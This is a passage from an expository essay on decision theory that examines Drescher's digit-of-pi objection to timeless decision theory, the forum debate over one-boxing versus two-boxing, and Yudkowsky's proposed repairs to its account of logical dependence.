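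The flaw therefore affects any agent that likes money, not just one with an unusual interest in the digits of pi. Such an agent two-boxes whenever it sees the million. The simulator detects this, so the agent finds a full box only when the digit is zero, about one time in ten.

On these figures, timeless decision theory agrees with both of its rivals, which recommend two-boxing here as they did with the earlier transparent boxes. Evidential decision theory gives the same values as those above, since two-boxing in front of a full box is conclusive evidence that the digit is zero. Surgery kept timeless decision theory from making the evidential mistake about chewing gum, but Yudkowsky's definition of dependence leads to a mistake of the same kind here, because the agent two-boxes on the grounds that doing so is good news about pi.

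### Inferential dependence in place of counterfactual dependence

According to Drescher, the theory went wrong because it required what would have been different if C had returned something else, but its definition supplied only what an agent could infer from C's output. The full box is like the wet sidewalk in Yudkowsky's sprinkler example. It has two possible explanations, so ruling out one is evidence for the other, just as learning that the sprinkler was off is evidence of rain.

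A commenter thought the dispute was only about the word "depends". On Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water depends on a litmus test because the test lets us infer the acidity, which is alarming only to someone who takes "depends" to mean something stronger. Drescher replied that the word's everyday associations were beside the point. In this theory, "depends on" is a technical term for the criterion that determines which nodes the agent must alter along with C. E meets the criterion, so the agent alters E and makes the wrong choice, whatever the relation is called.

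JGWeissman raised a more technical doubt. In his causal graph of the problem, the digit helps determine whether the predictor fills the box. To get from the agent's choice to the digit, he would have to follow that arrow backward, from the full box to pi, and he didn't think the theory allowed this. Drescher answered that his argument used a separate logical link from C to E, not a causal arrow run in reverse. The agent adds this link to the graph because E passes the test for dependence, and surgery on C then changes E while moving only forward along the arrows.

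The problem depends on the digit being a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor had rolled a ten-sided die and used "the die shows zero" in place of E. The agent could make the same inference from the full box, and two-boxing would still be conclusive evidence of a zero. But the roll is a physical event that happened before the agent chose, and nothing in the theory's graph would put it downstream of C, so the agent would hold the roll fixed when it imagined a different choice. Yudkowsky's definition covers links between computations, which allows the digit of pi to count as downstream of C.

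Drescher thinks the correct counterfactual does not change the digit. In his view, if an agent looking at the million were to two-box, the large box would probably have been empty, even though it is visibly full. He says "probably" because the digit might be zero, in which case the box would still have been full. Anyone who rejects one-boxing with transparent boxes will also reject this counterfactual, but even a committed two-boxer can agree that taking the small box doesn't affect the digits of pi.

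Drescher thought the gap in the definition was serious because filling it would mean solving decision theory's original problem. An agent that imagines a different choice has to hold some facts fixed and let others vary to fit, and rival theories already disagreed about which facts to hold fixed in Newcomb's problem. He wrote in the discussion below *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* that "figuring out the counterfactual consequences of a decision is the main thing" that a decision theory is supposed to do.

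He also doubted that an agent able to do this would still need the rest of timeless decision theory. If it had a reliable method for answering counterfactual questions about mathematics, it could tell that D would change with C and that E would not. It could then describe the whole problem mathematically, including the predictor and the boxes, and work out directly whether the box would contain a million dollars if C returned "one-box". It could do the same for "two-box" and choose the better option, without drawing a causal graph or performing surgery on it.

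## Whether to accept the result and take both boxes

Some readers of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* did not think the theory needed fixing. Near the end of the discussion, a commenter proposed that timeless decision theory should "just bite the bullet" and take both boxes. The commenter imagined a variant in which module E flashes a green light if the digit is zero, and the agent longs to see the flash but has no interest in pi. When the million is there, an agent that takes both boxes will see the flash and be delighted, while an agent that takes only the large box will not see it. The commenter asked why anyone in that position would take one box.

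### The green light

The comment is brief and leaves some steps unstated. With those steps filled in, and with an idea from another exchange in the same discussion, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent wants to see the green light flash more than it wants any of the money.
2. The light flashes if and only if the digit is zero.
3. The agent sees the million, so exactly one of D and E is true.
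4. D is never wrong. So among agents that see the million, all those that two-box see the flash and none of those that one-box do.
5. By taking both boxes, the agent can make itself one of those that see the flash.
6. An agent should do what will get it the thing it most wants.

Therefore the agent should take both boxes.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the situation, and premise 4 follows from the predictor's rule. Premise 6 is vague, but every decision theory includes some version of it. The dispute is about premise 5, the step from a fact about two groups of agents to a claim about what one agent can bring about.

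Replacing the digit with a green light makes that move sound more natural. It changes what the agent wants but gives the agent no new way to get it, because the light responds only to E and nothing the agent does with the boxes affects E. Similarly, a patient waiting for the results of a blood test may want to see the word "negative" on the report, but the word depends on the blood, so wanting to see it gives the patient no more control than wanting to be healthy does. The move sounds more natural with the light because people turn lights on every day, while hardly anyone believes they can make a digit of pi zero. If the light flashes after the agent has chosen, the flash is also a future event, and we are used to thinking of the future as open.

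### A thousand agents of each kind

Another reader had asked why two-boxing was the wrong decision. The reader argued that if the predictor is perfect and an agent that follows timeless decision theory sees the million, then the digit must be zero, however unlikely that was beforehand. Drescher replied by imagining many trials, each with a different value of i and a different agent that badly wants its own digit to be zero.

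He gave his answer in proportions, which are easier to follow with round numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 agents that would one-box on seeing a full box and 1,000 that would two-box. Suppose also that every agent that finds the large box empty takes both boxes, since D does not simulate that case and leaving the $1,000 would gain nothing. About one digit in ten is zero, so the results are roughly these:

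| | Digit is zero | Digit is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 100 find an empty box, see the flash and leave with $1,000 | 900 find the million, see no flash and leave with $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 100 find the million, see the flash and leave with $1,001,000 | 900 find an empty box, see no flash and leave with $1,000 |

About 100 agents in each group see the flash, so being willing to two-box has not produced any extra zeros. It has changed which agents find a full box, and 900 one-boxers see the million but only 100 two-boxers do. One-boxers leave with about $900,000 on average, and two-boxers with about $101,000.

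The connection between two-boxing and zeros appears only if one leaves out the agents with empty boxes. Among those agents the connection is reversed, because all 100 one-boxers see the flash and none of the 900 two-boxers do. Someone who studied only them might conclude that being willing to one-box makes digits zero. Both patterns arise because the predictor's rule for filling an agent's box depends partly on the agent's digit.

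The same thing happens whenever people see only part of a population and what they are studying affects which part they see. Restaurants with both bad food and a bad location soon close, so the surviving restaurants in bad locations tend to have good food. A diner can use this to choose where to eat, but an owner would be making a mistake by moving to a back street to improve the cooking.

Suppose the predictor uses each value of i twice, once for a one-boxer and once for a two-boxer. The two agents in each pair have the same digit, so either both see the flash or neither does. The million goes to the one-boxer if the digit is not zero and to the two-boxer if it is. The comparison in premise 4, between one-boxers and two-boxers that see the million, is therefore always between agents with different digits.

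One reader admitted to having overlooked the trials in which the digit is not zero, but asked whether problems of this kind are supposed to happen only once. Drescher agreed that this one does, but thought it was still useful to look at many trials with the same structure, because they show which counterfactual probabilities apply to a single trial. This is reasonable up to a point, since people judge a single coin toss by how such coins usually land. But someone has to decide which trials count as having the same structure, and an agent that already sees a million dollars may think that trials with empty boxes have a different one.

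### Counting only the agents that see the million

A commenter objected that the agent knows its own box is full, so it should ignore the 1,000 agents whose boxes are empty. Of the 1,000 that remain, 900 one-box, get $1,000,000 and see no flash. The other 100 two-box, get $1,001,000 and see the flash. Every two-boxer in this group does better than every one-boxer, both in money and in what the agent most wants. The commenter asked why the agent, which seems free to join either set, should not two-box.

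Ignoring possibilities that the evidence has ruled out is normally good practice. A driver who can see that a drawbridge is down crosses it even if it is usually up. Anyone who thinks the agent should take account of trials in which it would have seen something else needs to explain why this case is different.

The objection is also more interesting because the commenter agreed with Drescher about the ordinary transparent boxes and would leave the $1,000 there. If the predictor in that problem is perfect, no two-boxer finds the million, so there are no rich two-boxers for the agent to join. The digit-of-pi problem has 100 rich two-boxers, who do better than anyone else in the table. The commenter's rule therefore seems to allow one-boxing with the ordinary transparent boxes and two-boxing in the digit-of-pi problem, without relying on the causal theorist's claim that it is always better to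 take an extra $1,000.

But the rule leads to a different choice in the ordinary transparent-box problem once the predictor can make mistakes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, about ten of every 1,000 two-boxers will find the million and leave with $1,001,000. They are the biggest winners among the agents that see a full box. If an agent should join the biggest winners who see what it sees, it should take both boxes here too. An error rate of one in a billion would have the same effect, given enough trials. Anyone who one-boxes in the ordinary problem only because there are no rich two-boxers must therefore switch once the predictor is less than perfect. This isn't a difficulty for committed two-boxers, who already take both boxes without the rule.

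Drescher answered the objection as he usually did, by arguing that if the agent were to two-box, the large box would probably have been empty. He noted that the same question arises with the ordinary transparent boxes and declined to repeat that debate.

He answers by rejecting premise 5. On his view, an agent considering two-boxing should imagine itself among all 1,000 two-boxers, most of whom see neither the million nor the flash, rather than among the 100 lucky ones. The chance of a flash is then one in ten whichever choice the agent makes, so the flash is no reason to prefer either, but the million is a strong reason to one-box.

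Someone who wants to keep premise 5 has to reject this counterfactual. They can say that the box would still have been full, because it is full now and the agent's choice can't empty it. They then also have to say that the digit would have been zero, because the box is empty whenever the simulator correctly predicts two-boxing and the digit isn't zero. Causal theorists accept the claim about the box but reject the one about the digit. They think that if the agent had two-boxed after the simulator predicted one-boxing, the simulator would have been wrong. In the set-up this never happens, but causal theorists still consider such cases when they work out what an act would bring about.

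The paired trials give some support to Drescher. For each of the 900 one-boxers that found the million, the two-boxer with the same digit found an empty box and saw no flash. If that two-boxer's result shows what would have happened to the one-boxer had it been willing to two-box, then two-boxing would have cost the one-boxer the million and gained it nothing it wanted. The comparison shows what Drescher means when he says that the box would have been empty, but it doesn't prove him right, because it holds the digit fixed and lets the prediction vary, and both are mathematical facts.

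Drescher has also defended counting the trials that the agent knows it is not in. In one variant of Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real*, the large box is visibly empty, and he argues that it is still rational to give up the $1,000 for the sake of a larger reward that the agent would have received if a random event had turned out differently. As a general practice, he recommends making such decisions using the probabilities the agent had before it learned how the event turned out. In the digit-of-pi problem, this means that the agent should choose as though it had not yet looked in the box. Few people would accept this without further argument, because it requires an agent to set aside something it knows.

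### Three reasons for taking both boxes

People who agree that the agent should take both boxes can disagree about why. A causal decision theorist wants the extra $1,000. An evidential decision theorist thinks that two-boxing would be good news about the flash. Under timeless decision theory, with Yudkowsky's original definition of dependence, two-boxing is a way to control the digit. When the agent wants to see the flash, all three reasons favor two-boxing, so they are easy to confuse. Varying how the agent feels about the flash makes them easier to tell apart.

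Let V be the value of the flash to the agent in dollars. V is negative if the agent would rather not see it. Let q be the probability that the agent gives to the digit being zero after it has seen the million but before it has decided. Causal decision theory uses the same q for both acts, because taking the small box has no effect on the light:

One-box: $1,000,000 + q × V

Two-box: $1,001,000 + q × V

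The difference is $1,000, whatever q and V are. Evidential decision theory, as before, makes two-boxing worth $1,000 + V more than one-boxing. Three agents with different feelings about the flash therefore get different advice:

| Agent's attitude to the flash | Gain from two-boxing, causal theory | Gain from two-boxing, evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Values seeing it at $10 million | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |
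| Values avoiding it at $10 million | $1,000 | −$9,999,000 |

An agent that dreads the flash will take both boxes if it follows causal decision theory, because it reasons that leaving $1,000 behind can't change whether the light will flash. If it follows evidential decision theory, it will take one box and be relieved to learn that its digit is not zero. A causal theorist will think this is like giving up chewing gum to avoid having the gene for throat abscesses.

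A causal theorist, then, accepts the conclusion of the argument from the green light but rejects premise 5, because the agent can't do anything about the flash. On this view, the agent should take the $1,000 anyway. An evidential theorist doesn't need premise 5 either. Evidential theory recommends taking both boxes if the agent would be gladder to learn that it had done so, and premise 4 is enough to establish that.

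The evidence about the digit comes from the agent's decision, not from seeing the full box. Suppose an agent does not know what sort of agent it is and initially thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box when faced with a million dollars. When it sees the million, it should become 90% confident that it will one-box, because 900 of the 1,000 agents with full boxes are one-boxers. Its probability that the digit is zero stays at 10%. That probability rises to 100% if it then decides to two-box and falls to 0% if it decides to one-box.

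An agent that already knows its own character can learn whether the digit is zero before it chooses. One participant in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* started from the premise that they were a one-boxer, inferred from the full box that the digit was not zero, and happily took the million. Someone who reasons this way learns nothing more about the light by choosing. This inference is as good as the inference from two-boxing to a zero digit, and it doesn't tempt anyone to think that the participant made the digit nonzero.

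Timeless decision theory gives the same figures as evidential decision theory but requires a stronger claim. The evidential theorist says only that the digit turns out to be zero for agents that two-box in front of a full box. The timeless theorist has to say that the digit would have been different if C had returned a different output.

### What the many trials can settle

The many-trials reply refutes this stronger claim. If agents could make their digits zero by two-boxing, two-boxers would have more zeros than one-boxers, but both have the same number. The paired trials also count against the response that control begins only when the agent looks into the box. Every two-boxer that finds the million and sees the flash is paired with a one-boxer that has the same digit and also sees the flash. The only thing two-boxing gave the first agent that the second lacked was a full box, which came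 from the simulator's forecast.

The reply has much less force against a causal theorist, who can accept every number in the table. On this view, the 900 one-boxers that found the million were lucky to be the sort of agent that the predictor rewards on nine digits out of ten, but each could then have taken another $1,000. A causal theorist will also grant, as in the original problem, that binding oneself beforehand to one-box would have been worthwhile. Schwarz describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so there is no later decision to assess.

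In the digit-of-pi problem, an agent that binds itself to one-box raises its chance of finding the million from 10% to 90%, which is worth nearly $800,000. Even an agent that badly wants to see the flash should want to do this, because its chance of seeing the flash is 10% either way. But if it has not bound itself and now sees a full box, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the two boxes. An evidential theorist who wanted to be bound an hour ago would now two-box, because two-boxing is better news given the new evidence.

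Anyone who counts the agents with empty boxes is judging the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. A formal calculation confirms that the one-boxers have the better policy. But causal and evidential theorists ask which act is best for an agent that has already seen the million. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later worked on a successor to timeless decision theory, think that the success of a pattern of behavior shows whether it is rational. Schwarz rejects that standard for the ordinary transparent boxes because two-boxing guarantees an extra $1,000, and his reason applies equally well here. The example of the 2,000 agents will persuade someone to one-box only if they already agree that an agent should be judged by its policy.

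One argument for judging by policy that does not depend on these trials is that an agent that makes its decisions one at a time may end up with a bad plan. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a game in which an agent one-boxes or two-boxes and then bets on whether the predictor got it right. Causal decision theory appears to allow the agent to one-box and then bet that the predictor was right. This plan pays $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing and loses $75 if it expected two-boxing. Two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $175 in the first case and loses $25 in the second, so it leaves the agent $50 better off whatever the predictor expected. A causal theorist can't easily dismiss this complaint, because it is a dominance argument like the one for two-boxing.

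The strongest case against judging by policy is a problem with much higher stakes called Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100 and taking Left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent knows that there is a bomb in Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that it should still take Left, because an agent disposed to do so keeps its life and its $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. A critic would reply that this doesn't help an agent that knows it is in the exceptional case and could save its life for $100.

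The policy view is much easier to accept in the digit-of-pi problem. An agent that follows the better policy and sees a full box leaves with a million dollars and gives up only $1,000. But in both problems, the policy view requires the agent to give up something it can see is available, because agents that do so fare better overall.

Another option is to accept the advice without treating it as a theory of rational choice. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such choices appeal to people because of a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. Its author thinks this view is far less counterintuitive and leads to the same recommendations in practice. A causal theorist could then leave the $1,000 because an earlier self would have wanted to be the kind of agent who leaves it, while still believing that taking it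 would make them richer. People who feel no duty to their earlier selves would take the money.

Accepting two-boxing is harder for a timeless decision theorist than for a supporter of either rival theory. The theorist can't justify it by claiming to control the digit, because that claim is false. If the justification is that two-boxing is good news, the same reasoning would rule out chewing gum, which timeless decision theory recommends. Two-boxing because the million is already there and the other $1,000 is free would also justify two-boxing with the ordinary transparent boxes, where the theory recommends one-boxing. To keep its answers to those two problems, the theory needs a way to suppose that the predictor's forecast is different while the digit stays the same.

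## Repairing the causal graph

Yudkowsky suggested two ways to repair timeless decision theory's account of dependence, rather than defend its recommendation to take both boxes. He had already sent the suggestions to Drescher, and he posted that reply in the discussion below *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. One was to draw a causal graph of mathematics, showing which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he thought more promising, was to treat mathematical facts that an agent learns by observation differently from those it learns by proof. Either repair would have to let the agent imagine a different forecast without also imagining a different digit.

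### A graph of mathematical facts

In the calculator example, the unknown product has arrows to the displays, but no other mathematical fact has an arrow to the product. Yudkowsky's first idea was to add arrows between mathematical facts. The result would be a directed acyclic graph, like the sprinkler graph, in which every link has a direction and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. In the digit-of-pi problem, an arrow would presumably run from C to D, and D and E would each have an arrow to the fact that exactly one of them is true. Since no arrow would run from C to E, surgery on C would not change the digit.

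Drescher asked what the arrows would mean. If "makes true" means "logically implies", the graph has no obvious direction. "If D is true, E is false" is equivalent to "if E is true, D is false", because both mean only that D and E are not both true. Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky acknowledged that classical logic, unlike causation, has no preferred direction.

The truth values of any two of the statements "D is true", "E is true" and "exactly one of D and E is true" determine the truth value of the third. An agent that imagines D having a different truth value can keep E fixed and give up the claim that exactly one is true, or keep that claim and change E. Yudkowsky shared the intuition that E should stay fixed, but he admitted that D is "ultimately just as constant as E", so changing any of the three makes the agent's picture of mathematics equally inconsistent.

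Another commenter thought that a graph of logical implications would be highly cyclic, and infinite for most interesting mathematical theories. Surgery requires distinguishing what is upstream of a node from what is downstream, but in a cycle every node is both upstream and downstream of the others. The commenter could not see a satisfactory way to define surgery on such a graph.

Another objection is that, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If D is true, mathematics already implies it, so an agent that also assumes D is false can prove that the digit is zero, that it is seven, and any other statement. The commenter who raised this objection said that the agent would learn nothing from the graph. Changing D might instead produce a different but consistent system of mathematics, but then someone would have to explain how that system relates to the physical world that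 contains the boxes.

Surgery avoids such contradictions for a wet sidewalk because the graph lists its possible causes, and the agent can cut the links from all of them. But a mathematical fact can have many proofs, and cutting the link to one leaves the others in place. To imagine D being false, the agent would have to ignore every proof of it while keeping enough mathematics to work out what follows. Whether anyone can do this in a principled way is a question for the theory of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with an impossible "if" clause.

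Drescher noticed that applying Pearl's methods to an agent's probabilities for mathematical claims, instead of starting from logical implication, could produce an acyclic graph. But such a graph depends on what the agent knows. Until the mid-1980s, mathematicians knew of both the Taniyama conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem without suspecting a connection, so a graph of their uncertainty would have had no arrow between the two statements. They would have added one after learning of the connection, although the mathematical facts had not changed. In the digit-of-pi problem, the agent's uncertainty about D and E becomes perfectly correlated when it sees the million. A graph containing only D and E would have to link them, repeating the original mistake. To avoid this, the graph must also show how the agent learned that D and E are connected.

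### The box as a common effect

Yudkowsky's preferred repair adds this information. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true because it can see a full box, and the box has a physical history. In the graph that Yudkowsky reached after several exchanges with Drescher:

- C has a logical link to D, since the simulation computes the same thing as the agent.
- D has an arrow to a physical event, the simulator's report.
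- E has an arrow to another physical event, the report of the module that computes the digit.
- Both reports have arrows to the large box, which is full if exactly one of them is "true".

When the agent performs surgery on C, it changes D, the simulator's report and the contents of the box. It does not change E, because the only path from C to E runs forward to the box and then backward along an arrow. Two-boxing therefore cannot make the digit zero. JGWeissman had drawn much the same graph when he objected that Drescher's argument needed to follow an arrow backward. His objection holds in the repaired graph because the repair removes the separate logical link from C to E.

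The payoffs under the repaired theory are easy to calculate. V is again the dollar value of a zero to the agent, and q its probability of a zero before it decides. With E held fixed, the two options are worth:

One-box: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + q × V

Two-box: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 + q × V

The term q × V is the same in both lines, so wanting a zero no longer gives the agent a reason to two-box. If q is 0.1, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, not counting that shared term. The repaired theory therefore recommends one-boxing, as Drescher thinks it should.

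### Theorem provers and the universe's program

The graph gives the answer that Drescher and Yudkowsky wanted, but the theory also needs a rule that leads an agent to draw it this way. Yudkowsky first appealed to the difference between proof and observation. The agent has looked into a box but has not proved that exactly one of D and E is true, so perhaps it should not use what it saw to decide which computations depend on C.

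One commenter thought the original definition already implied this, because it described dependence relative to the agent's "logical knowledge". Another proposed a simple procedure along the same lines, in which the agent first uses only proofs to work out which mathematical facts follow from each possible output of C. It then adds those facts to its causal graph and applies causal decision theory as usual. This gives the right result for Drescher's problem, but another commenter described a game with a three-valued computation in which an agent does badly if it is not allowed to reason through its observations.

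Drescher doubted that the two kinds of knowledge were meaningfully different. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, the user learns this by looking at a screen, but the screen shows the result of mathematical reasoning. Drescher thought the theory would make even worse mistakes if it didn't let an agent use such results. For example, an agent might rely on a computer's proof that a predictor's shortcut always gives the same answer as C. If the agent had to ignore the proof, it would treat the forecast as independent of its choice and take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

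If the agent may use such results, however, the predictor can recreate the problem. Let U be the program of the universe, consisting of its physical laws and initial conditions. The predictor simulates enough of the universe to establish that U leads to a million dollars in the box, and it includes this mathematical fact in its briefing. Even with its eyes closed, the agent now knows from the predictor's mathematical reasoning that the box is full, and it can infer the digit from its choice as before. Drescher added that we could regard the universe as a computer working out the consequences of U. Every observation would then be a result of mathematical reasoning.

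Yudkowsky had asked Drescher for a case in which an agent, without relying on any physical observation, wrongly treats one mathematical fact as depending on another. The briefing is not quite such a case, because the agent has to hear it. But hearing a briefing is no more of an observation than reading a theorem prover's output, so a rule that excluded the briefing for that reason would also have to exclude the prover's output.

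### Where the decision has already been computed

Yudkowsky's next proposal applies whether the agent looked at C's result or proved it. Whenever C finishes running somewhere in the physical world, the agent draws a causal boundary around the result. Anything that used the result counts as a physical effect of it, and the agent cannot use those effects to create new logical links. His principle was that C controls something else only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already computed C.

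The million in the box is on the far side of this boundary because the simulator ran, its answer helped determine whether the predictor filled the box, and the agent saw the outcome. By contrast, a programmer might prove that two programs always return the same answer without running C or knowing what the answer is, so there is no result to draw a boundary around. If the agent's program is one of the two, the agent can treat its choice as controlling the other program's output.

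Yudkowsky remarked that without such a principle, a decision would be "correlated" with the price of fish and the weather. Suppose a radio announcer knows what the simulator reported and whether it is raining in Lisbon. The announcer truthfully says that either the agent will one-box or it is raining in Lisbon, but not both. The agent can now infer the weather from its decision, but no one would conclude that the agent can stop the rain by one-boxing. The announcer could do the same with any fact, including a digit of pi.

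The boundary rule handles Drescher's cases better than the distinction between proof and observation does. A theorem prover can show that two programs are equivalent without running either, so the agent may use its result. But the predictor that proves the box is full has simulated a universe in which D runs and its answer affects the box. The agent should therefore treat the theorem in the briefing as it would treat seeing the million.

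The rule still has a gap. Whether exactly one of D and E is true is a mathematical fact, so someone could prove that exactly one is true by studying both programs, without computing the answer to either. No one would have computed C, so the rule would not require a boundary, and the agent would again treat the digit as something it controls. This would be a mistake, because the proof would give the agent no more control over the digit than looking in the box does. Such a proof may be out of reach for a real agent and a remote digit of pi.

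### A sheet of paper that reads "Defect"

Yudkowsky admitted that the boundary rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but pointed out that it also solved a problem he had not been thinking about. In that problem, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an unknown opponent, X, and the predictor truthfully reports that both players make the same choice. Yudkowsky argued that this is not enough reason to cooperate, because X might be a sheet of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor could have simulated the agent, read the paper and found that the agent's choice matched it.

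In the repaired graph, the agent's choice and the writing on the paper are separate causes of the predictor's report. When the agent imagines cooperating, the imagined report changes but the paper still reads "Defect". The agent would therefore gain nothing by cooperating, so it defects. If it had instead learned that it and X run equivalent programs, X's choice would also change when the agent imagined choosing differently, and the agent would have a reason to cooperate.

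Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the report rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, leaving mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which is better. On this view, it doesn't matter why the choices match. If the predictor had reported opposite choices, the same commenter would have defected, since the only outcomes left would have one player defecting and the other cooperating.

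This argument has the same form as the one for two-boxing to get a zero, with a sheet of paper in place of the digit. In each case, a truthful report or a full box leaves two possible combinations, and the agent tries to choose the better one. An evidential decision theorist can accept this, because cooperating would be good news about X. A timeless decision theorist who accepts it has to say that the ink on the paper depends on the agent's choice, and should then say the same about the digit of pi.

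A different argument for cooperating doesn't depend on the ink changing. The agent may not know whether X is a sheet that reads "Defect", a sheet that reads "Cooperate" or a copy of the agent, and cooperating is worthwhile against a copy. This is a good point, but how much it matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual defection pays each $1, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. After hearing the report, the agent gives probability c to X being a copy and divides the rest equally between the two sheets. Under the repaired theory, cooperating gains $2 against a copy, loses $1 against the "Defect" sheet and loses $2 against the "Cooperate" sheet. Cooperating is therefore better only if c is more than 3/7, or about 43%. The commenter who said the reason for the match was irrelevant would cooperate whatever the value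 of c.

The commenters also disagreed about what it would mean for an agent to cooperate when it knows the sheet reads "Defect". Cooperating would make the predictor's report false, but the problem assumes its reports are true. One commenter called this playing chicken with the predictor and suggested that an agent who tries it may exist only hypothetically. Some were happy with that, since a hypothetical agent's loss doesn't hurt the real agent. Another replied that choosing not to exist over mutual defection was "not obviously a neutral choice".

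In a further reply, a commenter argued that an agent does not get to choose the Nth digit of pi just because the predictor says its answer will match that digit, and that a hypothetical agent likewise cannot choose whether it is hypothetical. This argument supports Yudkowsky's treatment of the paper, but it leaves open whether an agent would do better to commit in advance to cooperating whenever it hears such a report. One commenter thought that many agents should, because some of their opponents will be copies that hear the same report.

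### Nesov's calculator

In Yudkowsky's repair, the agent holds some facts fixed while imagining a different choice. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same forum, devised a thought experiment that makes it harder to say how confident the agent should be about those facts.

A student taking a test has to say whether the value of a complicated formula, Q, is even or odd. Before using a calculator, the student thinks the two are equally likely. The calculator, which is right 99% of the time, displays "even". The predictor then asks the student to consider a counterfactual situation in which the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula. The predictor will write whatever answer the student chooses on the test sheet in that counterfactual situation. The student is 99% sure that Q is even, so should the answer be "even" there too?

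One answer is yes. Q is a mathematical expression, so its value doesn't depend on what a calculator displays. If Q is probably even, the calculator in the counterfactual situation is probably wrong.

The case for "odd" comes from considering many tests. Suppose Q is even in 100 tests and odd in another 100. The calculator displays "odd" for one of the even formulas and 99 of the odd ones. If the predictor writes "odd" on every sheet where the calculator displayed "odd", it will be right on 99 of those 100 sheets, compared with one if it writes "even".

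A causal graph helps explain the disagreement. Both Q and any fault in the calculator influence the display. Surgery on the display doesn't affect Q, which is upstream and keeps its 99% chance of being even, so the answer is "even". One commenter observed that the answer depends on where the counterfactual departs from reality. If only the display differs, the student should say "even". If the display differs because the predictor repaired an error inside the calculator, the original "even" was wrong and the student should say "odd". Another commenter thought that setting the display by hand cuts its connection with Q, so the student knows nothing about Q in the counterfactual. But surgery doesn't change upstream probabilities, so the student can still rely on what the real calculator showed.

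Nesov used the case to ask why knowledge from observation seems to apply in the real situation but not in the counterfactual one. He then changed the example to weaken the contrast with proof. In the new version, the student's real method is wrong once in a trillion times, while the calculator in the counterfactual situation is wrong once in ten. Nesov thought the predictor should still write down what the poor calculator shows, judging by the probabilities held before either result was known. He said the same about a case in which the student has proved the answer, because people can make mistakes in proofs too. If he is right, proof does not give the student knowledge that always carries over to counterfactual situations. Someone who holds Q fixed will reply that the proof is about Q itself and that an unreliable calculator elsewhere is no reason to doubt it.

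### How sure should the agent be about the digit?

The same difficulty affects the digit-of-pi problem, because the agent still needs a probability for the digit it holds fixed. The earlier calculation used 0.1, which is right only if the agent initially considered itself equally likely to one-box or two-box. An agent that expected to two-box will take the full box as strong evidence of a zero.

| Agent's initial confidence that it would one-box | Probability of a zero after seeing the million | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
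|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 5% | About 68% | About $321,000 | About $680,000 |

These values leave out q × V, which is the same for both acts. The second agent thinks the digit is probably zero and holds that belief fixed. When it imagines one-boxing, D becomes true while E probably stays true, so the box is probably empty. It therefore takes both boxes, as it expected to. The theory's recommendation changes at an initial confidence of roughly 10%, and agents on either side of that figure can end up acting as they expected. The repair removes the wish for a zero from the calculation, but it doesn't guarantee one-boxing.

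In a problem that Yudkowsky mentioned in his reply to Drescher, the agent's expectations undermine themselves instead. The agent must pick red or green. The predictor says that a simulation of the agent, given the same information, picked the wrong color and got shot. If the agent expects to pick red, it infers that green is right and wants to switch, but once it expects to pick green, it infers that red is right. Yudkowsky thought this problem should stay unsolvable, meaning that the agent loses whatever it does. The right color doesn't depend on the choice and ought to stay fixed, but the agent's belief about it changes whenever its expected choice does. He said it was not completely clear how to reconcile this with timeless decision theory.

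Drescher thought the agent should regard the two colors as equally bad and flip a coin. He added that an agent that may still change its mind has no good reason to treat a provisional intention as evidence of its final choice. This advice also helps an agent that is only leaning toward taking both of Drescher's boxes. It helps less if the agent has watched itself take both boxes in a hundred similar games, because its expectation then rests on a record rather than a passing intention. Such an agent could still avoid the problem by using 0.1, the probability it gave to a zero before it looked in the box. But it would then be ignoring something it had learned, and the causal boundary does not require it to do so.

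### The missing definition

Drescher also asked Yudkowsky whether the repair was circular. The boundary rule applies to physical facts that "depend on" C, such as the contents of the box, but the original definition of dependence covered only relations between computations. The graph's arrows could not define dependence for physical facts, because the agent must know what depends on C before it can draw them. Drescher pointed out that the theory gives "wildly different answers" under different definitions of dependence.

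Yudkowsky answered by separating two layers of uncertainty. The mathematical layer has no preferred direction, so an agent may reason from C to D or from D to C. The physical layer is an ordinary causal graph built on top of the mathematical one. To imagine a different choice, the agent first works out the consequences in the mathematical layer and then follows the arrows through the physical one. If it has observed something that C already influenced, the observation stays in the physical layer, even when it reveals a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky accepted that this required a special rule and said he could only hope the rule would follow from something more elegant.

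The two layers reduce the circularity without removing it. An agent can use ordinary causal reasoning to trace the box back to the simulator's report. But it still needs the mathematical layer to recognize the simulator as a computation that depends on C, and in that layer dependence is still defined by what the agent can infer. Recognizing the dependence is straightforward if D is an exact copy. It is much less clear for the predictor that simulated Andy in rooms of other colors, since that predictor never ran C itself and only gathered good evidence about C's output. The rule does not specify whether this counts as having already computed C.

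Drescher replied to JGWeissman that he could not yet work out what either revised theory would recommend in any particular scenario. He asked Yudkowsky to set out each version in one place and define every sense of "dependency" it used, though he acknowledged that the request might be premature. The exchange in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* ends there, without those definitions.

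## Choosing a policy before looking in the box

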